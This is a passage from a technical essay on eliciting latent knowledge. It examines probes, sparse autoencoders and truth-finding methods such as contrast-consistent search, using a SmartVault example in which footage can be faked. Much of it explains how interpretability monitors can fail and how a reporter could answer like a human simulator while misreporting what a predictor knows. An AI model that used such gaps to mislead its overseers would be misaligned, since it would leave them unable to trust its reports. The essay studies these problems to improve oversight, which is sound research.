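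The network also uses the ownership information that the probes detect. Nanda and colleagues changed the represented owner of a square by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

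So the network did represent the board, but in terms of "mine" rather than colour. A team that tried only linear colour probes could reasonably have reported that it did not represent the board at all. The concept is easy to translate, since every Othello player has the concept "mine" and converting it into colour takes one multiplication. But the researchers could tell that the colour probes were missing something because they could compute the true board for any list of moves and see how often a probe was wrong. The SmartVault's owner has no correct answers to check a probe against for the thefts that matter.

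Even this network does not always work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, it often had the legal moves right at a layer before the whole board became readable. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board in these endgames still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the board computation.

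A more serious problem appears when an opponent looks for mistakes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used adversaries to test networks that had learned a board game from move sequences. For most of the networks, at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every game, and the study concludes that their implicit models of the game are not sound. A network's internal board can therefore be accurate in ordinary games but wrong in positions that an adversary finds.

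### AlphaZero: concepts that people had to learn

Othello-GPT's unexpected concept was one people already had. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a better place to look for concepts people lack, because it never saw a human game and plays better than any person. Much of what it knows is familiar, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes can recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

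They treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helps to explain a plan. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues take the continuation it prefers and one it rates clearly lower, and assume that the preferred one contains more of some useful idea. They then look for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

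v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ is the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activations after t moves of the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones narrows the search. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move, because those positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

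This procedure produces many vectors, some of which stand for well-known ideas or fit only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and it learned faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from AlphaZero's own games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would remain.

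The second filter is a rough guide to what people don't know. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games, so an idea could pass as new just because grandmasters seldom reach positions where it applies.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

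This is a small study, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The student network experiment used random positions to control for general improvement, but the grandmaster experiment had no such control.

The concepts seem to be new combinations of old ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. Several moves later it sacrifices its queen, which works only because that pawn has moved. Any strong player knows about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but the players in the study found the combinations unnatural. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have firm habits about which concepts apply in which positions, whereas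 AlphaZero formed its own. They admit that it is not always clear, even to them, what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The evidence supports this for some of that knowledge. The method kept only concepts that had already taught another network something, so it cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Learning to use a concept is also not the same as translating it. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves without being able to say what the concept was, whereas the SmartVault's owner needs an answer in words that already have a meaning.

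### The case for convergence

If intelligent systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, these experiments should be typical and messy mismatches rare. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has turned this expectation into a research programme on natural abstractions. An abstraction here is a compact summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction, as the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

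Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's. A latent is a variable in an agent's model that it does not observe directly. Consider a latent Λ and two observations, X₁ and X₂. In the exact case, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

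Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. H measures the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so redundancy means that either observation alone determines Λ. In their standard example, the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Both regions have the same temperature, and their states are otherwise independent, so temperature is a natural latent, at least to a close approximation.

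Suppose that Alice and Bob have different models that assign the same probabilities to all the observations, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent Bob uses, if hers also satisfies redundancy. Without further assumptions, no weaker condition guarantees this.

The first half holds because Alice's latent can be read from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two observations are independent once Bob's latent is fixed. If Alice's latent could still vary at that point, both observations would vary with it, so they would not be independent. Bob's latent must therefore determine hers. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof.

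This gives a reason to expect translations to exist, where Christiano and colleagues had only an intuition. It applies less well to the SmartVault. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about the observations, but the predictor is valuable because it forecasts them better than people do. The redundancy condition also fails if the observations are camera footage, because perfectly faked footage contains no evidence that the diamond is gone. One could instead count the whole contents of the room as observations, but people have not observed all of that. The theorem also puts no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be. A translator can exist and still be longer than a human simulator, so the theorem doesn't rule out ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty.

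A further assumption is that the concepts people care about are among the natural ones. Even for temperature, a favourable case, physicists must decide how coarsely to group the microscopic states when they derive it from the motion of molecules. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes that a wide variety of systems should converge on the same concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved several of Wentworth's earlier results, but they criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the programme occupies the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers.

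Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when their designs and training data differ. The Othello experiment allows a small test of this hypothesis. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger language models of several designs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say these models converged on strikingly similar representations of the board.

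That is what the hypothesis predicts, but a game with fixed rules and 64 squares leaves networks few other good models to converge on. The adversarial tests of 2026 also complicate the idea that networks converge on reality, since they can predict ordinary games well with an unsound model of the game. Two networks can also agree with each other and both differ from people, which is a further problem for ontology identification. If networks do agree, a translation worked out for one might be easier to adapt to another, but somebody would still have to find the first translation.

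Language models represent some of the variables humans use. Garg re-examined a well-known claim that the Llama-2 models represent where places are. The spelling of a place's name alone explains 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world. Probes on the activations explained 63–77% of the remaining variation, so the models seem to represent something like latitude and longitude. For locations within New York City, the probes did no better than the spelling, so they give no evidence that the models represent coordinates within the city.

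### Several mechanisms at once

A model can share our concepts and still use them in ways that we do not. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have internal structures worth comparing with human understanding. One of their examples is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate features. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in many languages, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model claimed to be the bridge. But Beckmann and Queloz conclude that these models differ from people in their "parallel exploitation of heterogeneous mechanisms", meaning that a model may use memorised facts, crude shortcuts and a general method side by side for the same task.

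They describe a one-layer network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113 (so 55 + 71 gives 13). At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it became nearly perfect on new sums as well. The researchers found that it was turning each number a into an angle of 360° × a/113 and adding the angles with trigonometric identities such as

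cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Hardly anyone adds this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method. The researchers also disabled parts of the network and found that the method had developed alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A circuit in a Claude model also combines parallel routes to the answer when doing ordinary addition.

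The Othello network's endgame shortcut fits this pattern, which makes translation harder even when every part is easy to understand. Suppose a SmartVault predictor has one component that models the room and another that has learned that footage after a certain alarm usually shows a diamond. If their outputs conflict, a reporter that reads the first will report that the diamond is gone, though the second may have produced the forecast. Both readings translate something the network computed. What counts as the predictor's knowledge depends on which component drives its output in that case, and a list of its concepts would not settle that. This problem is milder than the one ARC feared most, since people can name both components, but no single set of variables accounts for the predictor's behaviour.

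### What interpretability has to assume

Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks have to assume that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it.

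Ayonrinde and Jaburi base part of their case on compression. A network that does well on unseen data must have picked up some regularity, which by definition has a shorter description than the data. So a network that generalises contains structure that researchers can look for, not just billions of unrelated numbers. But a short description need not be comprehensible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. They also acknowledge that some networks have only memorised answers or rely on faulty heuristics. The argument therefore makes structure likely but doesn't show whether people can understand it, as interpretability requires.

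The rest of the support comes from examples, and it is weaker than the number of successes suggests. Researchers could understand the Othello board, the rotating numbers and the chess concepts, but these examples come from closed worlds with exact rules, and researchers are more likely to publish the mechanisms they manage to explain. A fair test would randomly sample a large model's computations and count how many of them people could explain well enough to predict what the model does next.

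Eliciting latent knowledge requires less understanding than this principle does, because the SmartVault's owner does not have to understand the predictor's algorithm. Finding the few variables that determine whether the camera shows the real room would be enough, even if the rest stayed obscure. However, eliciting latent knowledge requires more accuracy than scientific explanation does. An explanation of Othello-GPT that holds for 99% of squares is an excellent scientific result, but a search for plans that look safe will favour the cases where a similarly accurate translation is wrong.

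## Why is translating beliefs harder than labelling features?

Researchers looking for the few variables that would settle the SmartVault question usually start by listing the features a tool can separate inside a network and labelling each one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. A team could complete all three and still not know whether the predictor represents the diamond as gone.

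### How researchers label features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by storing each property as a direction in its activations. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer, x. It rewrites them as a much longer list of feature strengths, f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

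f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Training sets the numbers in E, e, D and d, and σ turns negative values into zeros. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. Neither depends on what the features mean. Researchers hope that the accurate code with the lowest penalty will have one feature for each concept.

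The features are labelled afterwards, usually by a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They picked 200 features at random and, for each, collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini read these passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses. Labels for one type of autoencoder averaged 0.90, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

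This score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active on passages like those in the test. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that it also depends on how fine-grained the concepts are and on which models write and judge the labels. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one word in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so it could not test the label. The half-and-half test avoids that problem, but averaging the scores hides differences between features because every feature counts equally. Across hundreds of autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that the features accounting for the largest share of the activity were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate each other.

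### What a correct label leaves out

Suppose a feature in the SmartVault predictor is labelled "the diamond is in the room", and the label passes every test. The owner still can't assume the diamond is there whenever the feature is active.

A feature may be active only because the predictor is considering a possibility. In the earlier example, the predictor gave a 2% chance that the picture was genuine and the diamond was present. It had to represent that possibility to give it a probability, so a feature for it might be active even though the predictor had almost ruled it out. The feature's strength might track the probability or how much the possibility matters to the forecast, and a label written from the passages that activate the feature doesn't show which of these it tracks. Zhang and Wang make the related point that a feature can meet all their criteria for interpretability without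 later layers using it in the way its label suggests.

A feature may also represent someone else's belief rather than the model's. To predict footage of a guard, a predictor has to predict what the guard will do, which depends on whether the guard thinks the diamond is safe. A feature that represents the guard's belief would be active in nearly the same scenes as one that represents whether the diamond is actually safe.

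Some of what the network computes may have no matching feature. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' better autoencoders, the reconstruction accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, which left 15% without labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a gap, from a comparison of two autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2. The one with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had nothing similar, and its reconstructions were noticeably worse where the phrase occurred.

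Finally, a label can be right on every test input and wrong elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The researchers could detect this only because, as with the Othello board, they knew the right answers.

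### A predictor made of cells

Even with perfect labels, someone has to know how to combine them. Suppose a predictor has one variable for each small cell of the SmartVault, as in ARC's example of a variable for every point in space. Each variable stores what its cell contains, such as air, steel, diamond or light of a certain colour. There are 4,000 cells inside the vault and another 50 directly in front of the camera lens. If all 4,050 variables are labelled correctly, the owner can look up the contents of any cell.

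"The diamond is in the vault" is not on the list. It is a function of thousands of cells, and the predictor may never compute it, because the cells are all it needs to forecast the footage. The answer follows from what the predictor has worked out, as a total follows from a column of figures that nobody has added up. To get it, the owner has to choose a function. Here are two candidates:

- F answers yes if any of the 4,000 cells inside the vault contains diamond.
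- G answers yes if the 50 cells in front of the lens contain light that forms a picture of a diamond.

| Scene | F | G | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal and the camera has a clear view | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | no | no | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a perfect fake screen | no | yes | no |

G gives the same answers as a human simulator, even though it reads only the predictor's own variables and every label it relies on is correct. Anyone can see that F is the right choice here, because the cells have names and the function is short. Someone learning the function from labelled scenes would have no reason to prefer F.

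Many functions besides these two also fit the labels. A grid of ten cells, each either full or empty, has 1,024 possible states. If people label 1,000 of them, 24 remain unlabelled, and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) yes-or-no functions agree with every label.

A network might compute both F and G and store the answers as two separate features, but a sparse autoencoder could still merge them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The sparsity penalty can even be lower when the features are merged. Suppose the network stores the two answers along perpendicular unit vectors u and v. In every ordinary scene with a diamond, the activations contain u + v. Two separate features of strength 1 give a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along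 (u + v)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

People would label the merged feature "diamond in the vault", and in ordinary scenes the label would be perfect. With the fake screen in place, only v is present. If the autoencoder measured the merged feature along the feature's own direction, the feature would still be active, at half its usual strength.

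### Why many dictionaries fit the same answers

The grid is a case of a more general argument, which applies even to a reporter that never ignores or distorts what it reads. It has four premises:

1. To translate, a reporter needs a dictionary that assigns each human term to something in the predictor.
2. Training tests the dictionary only by whether the sentences that people accept come out true under it.
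3. If one dictionary passes this test, many others usually do too.
4. Since the test cannot distinguish among them, training may produce any of them. If people have made mistakes, it will favour a dictionary that makes the mistakes come out true.

It follows that a reporter can look up every term faithfully and still misreport what the predictor concluded.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies when sentences are true under an interpretation. An interpretation assigns objects to "diamond" and "vault" and a relation to "in", and "the diamond is in the vault" is true if that relation holds between those objects. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", has an interpretation that makes all of them true. Someone who can choose freely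 what the words stand for, and has enough objects to choose from, can therefore make almost any coherent story true, and a large network offers a great many objects. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation, but a translation from the predictor has no such check.

For a small example, suppose a thief carries a glass copy of the diamond in his pack, and the predictor tracks the location of both stones. Compare these dictionaries:

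| Human term | Intended meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the copy |
| "the copy" | the copy | the diamond |
| "in the vault" | in the vault | in the pack |
| "in the pack" | in the pack | in the vault |

Before any theft, the diamond is in the vault and the copy is in the thief's pack. Under the scrambled dictionary, "the diamond is in the vault" means that the copy is in the pack, so the sentence is true under both dictionaries. After the thief swaps the stones, it is false under both. If every labelled scene shows either an untouched vault or a completed swap, the labels can't distinguish the dictionaries. But suppose the thief takes the diamond, keeps the copy, and puts a picture in front of the camera. The copy is still in his pack, so a reporter using the scrambled dictionary wrongly outputs that the diamond is in the vault.

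In an extreme version, the reporter first predicts what a person would say, then constructs a dictionary that makes that answer true. It gives the same answers as a human simulator, but an inspector would find that every term in them refers to some part of the predictor.

### What causes and simplicity rule out

One reply is that a good dictionary must also respect how the predictor's variables affect each other, and that a simple dictionary is more likely to be right than a contrived one. Deleting the diamond from the predictor's state while the camera has a clear view changes the forecast footage, but deleting the copy in the thief's pack does not. People expect a diamond on a pedestal to affect the picture, so the scrambled dictionary fails. Simplicity rules out nearly all the 16.8 million functions on the toy grid, since most of them have no description much shorter than a list of their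 answers.

However, causal structure alone isn't enough to identify what each part of a network represents. An unlabelled diagram of small bodies circling a large one could show the solar system or an early model of the atom. The network's inputs and outputs help somewhat, because people know what some of them mean, such as which numbers are pixels. If the pixels come from a camera, this helps most with things closely tied to the image and least with things the camera can't see.

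On the grid, a causal test can distinguish F from G. With the fake screen in place, someone can delete the diamond from the vault's cells and see whether each function's answer changes. F's answer changes, but G's doesn't, and the person knows the diamond is gone because they deleted it. This works because every cell has a correct label. In a real network, the person would need part of the dictionary they are trying to test in order to choose what to delete. If developers also train a reporter to pass such tests, they face ARC's counterexample to Abram Demski's proposal, in which the reporter treats each edit as a coded message.

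Choosing the simpler candidate may give the wrong answer, as it can with ARC's penalty on complex reporters. Here it would mean choosing G, which reads 50 cells, over F, which reads 4,000. The network's training history could provide further evidence. A variable that first appears when diamonds enter the training data is a better candidate for "diamond" than one that was there before.

Together, these constraints probably reduce a huge number of dictionaries to a few. One of these is likely to report how things look, because appearances also have real causes and a short description, and this is the dictionary the SmartVault's owner most needs to exclude.

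### Different feature lists from the same network

In practice, the list of features for people to translate depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. The argument so far has rested on the assumption that the network has one correct list.

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They moved features between autoencoders of different sizes and found that small ones miss information that larger ones contain. But larger ones can merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and need only one. The sparsity penalty favours these compound features because fewer are active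 at a time.

Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. These splits explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but they suggest that no single dictionary size gives the right units for every purpose.

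The list of features depends on the random numbers from which training starts, as well as on the autoencoder's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only those numbers. They paired up the features of the resulting autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions were close enough in both the encoder and the decoder. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent. Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest partner in the other autoencoder had nothing to do with law.

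*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that two autoencoders may find the same small region of activation space but describe it with different axes, just as a flat surface can have many different pairs of axes. In a test on artificial data, 80 features each had their own direction, and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders found the 80 again in almost every run, while each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If this is right, the region is a stable fact about the network, which is reassuring, but the individual features that researchers label within it are not stable.

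More data helps but doesn't settle the matter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Label scores did not rise consistently with the amount of data, and in several settings they fell. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features will eventually agree, but the proof has to assume that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in question for anyone trying to identify a model's ontology.

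Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, so that they could compare the features autoencoders learned with the true ones. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. This is a bad sign for the SmartVault, because an unusual trick for fooling the camera would be rare in the data.

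Korznikov and colleagues also restricted autoencoders for real language models so that some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when researchers used the features to edit facts in the model. This is only limited evidence against trained autoencoders, because a feature's direction in the most successful restricted version could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. When they instead fixed at random what activates each feature, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

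### Comparison with plain probes

A list of features could still be useful without being unique. If it captures a model's concepts even roughly, it should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained some probes directly on the model's activations and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each task, they chose whichever method did best on validation data, as an engineer would. Including the feature-based probes among the options slightly reduced average performance. Those probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar inputs.

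Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for probes that use features. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage by combining information from every word of the text instead of only the last. Feature-based probes then beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of the tasks, but that fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on every word.

One of their results looks more promising for eliciting latent knowledge. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with the human labels on 25% of a sample. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was right more often than an ordinary probe trained on the human labels. The feature was not trained on those labels, so it was not fitted to their mistakes. ARC was looking for a reporter that avoids errors in its training labels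 in this way.

The evidence for that is thin, though. When a yes-or-no label is wrong, any method that disagrees with it is right, so a feature that disagrees more often will do better on the mislabelled sentences even if it disagrees at random. Over all the sentences, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate, so the feature made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones.

### What different safety aims require

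Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for this research, including monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition, predicting how they will act in new situations, and extracting their latent knowledge. These goals require very different amounts of translation.

Spotting a known pattern requires the least from interpretability tools. If developers have examples of a model helping with a cyberattack, they only need a detector that separates those examples from ordinary cases. The detector's features don't have to be unique or correctly labelled, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The living-room feature shows how such a detector fails when new cases differ.

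An audit for a hidden motive is harder because the auditors have no examples of the motive, so they need a list of features broad enough to contain a clue. They can tolerate wrong labels, since they can check a clue against the model's behaviour or training data and lose only time if it is false. A missing feature is more serious. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on one layer of a small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Finding no sign of a motive in one autoencoder's features is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

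Reading a model's goals requires distinguishing the outcomes it works towards from those it only predicts and those it attributes to other people, and knowing how the goals combine when they conflict. A list of features doesn't include this information. The auditors could also tolerate errors in a description because it was only a clue to follow up. Here the description of the goals is the result, so it has to be correct.

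Full translation is the most demanding aim. It means using what the model has worked out to answer any question in human terms, including questions about situations that people cannot check. The SmartVault's owner needs only a yes or no about one diamond, but that answer has to be right where F and G disagree.

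## How well do probes recover what a model believes?

An owner who wants a yes-or-no answer about one diamond may need only a probe for that question, not a list of features. Most research on such probes concerns language models and the truth of statements. In this research, a model's "belief" usually means only whatever in its activations tracks whether a statement is true. If a model's activations indicate that a statement is false but its output asserts it, the model may have latent knowledge.

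### Learning from labelled statements

To build a supervised truth probe, researchers collect statements that people have labelled true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations x at one layer, often at the last word, and fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

comes close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a "truth direction" in the activations. A simpler recipe, called difference in means, sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

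Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions carry over from one subject to another. Garg tested this claim by comparing their probes with a classifier that saw only the wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording classifier judged 49% of Spanish–English translations correctly, which is chance, while the probes judged 97% correctly in both a 13-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The probes must therefore have picked up something beyond wording. But when they were trained only on sentences that call one number larger than another, then tested on sentences that call one number smaller, their accuracy was 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. At 7%, nearly every answer was reversed, as it would be if the probe had learned to check whether the larger number comes first.

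Negation causes a similar reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on the negated versions was close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Accuracy on statements like those in training did not reveal this difference between layers.

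Correct labels do not determine what a probe learns, because it also matters how strongly the network represents each property. Suppose a SmartVault predictor stores two variables, a for whether the scene looks safe and r for whether the diamond is really there. Each is +1 or −1, and the predictor stores a at twice the strength, so its activations are (2a, r). In every labelled scene the two agree. The average is (2, 1) for safe scenes and (−2, −1) for thefts, so the difference in means points along (2, 1). A hidden theft has a = +1 and r = −1, which gives the activations (2, −1) and the score

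2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3

The score is positive, so the probe outputs "safe". If the predictor had stored r at twice the strength, the same recipe and labels would have given a score of −3 and the output "stolen".

### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". They record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" text they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. They then fit a probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

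[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could be consistent by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. To answer a new question, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and check whether the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so in their tests they used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

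Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with incorrectly answered questions. This hardly affected most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that model, at least, CCS did not simply follow the output.

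The SmartVault's owner needs to know whether this loss distinguishes what is true from what people believe. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect picture, and the question is "Is the diamond in the vault?" The table gives the loss for four features the probe might find.

| What the feature tracks | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
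| The truth | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | 0 |
| What people believe | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | 0 |
| A predictor's estimate that theft is 90% likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | [0.1 − (1 − 0.9)]² = 0 | min{0.1, 0.9}² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0.5 − (1 − 0.5)]² = 0 | min{0.5, 0.5}² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The truth and the mistaken belief both have a loss of zero, so the loss cannot distinguish them. The third row shows a worse problem. A feature that tracks the predictor's reasonable uncertainty has a higher loss than one that tracks people's confident mistake.

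Burns and colleagues relied instead on the hope that truth has consistency properties which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Burns suggested in a separate essay that if only a few features had these properties, people could list them and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between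 0 and 1. For any such probe and any yes-or-no rule, there is another probe whose answers follow that rule and which has the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of the loss.

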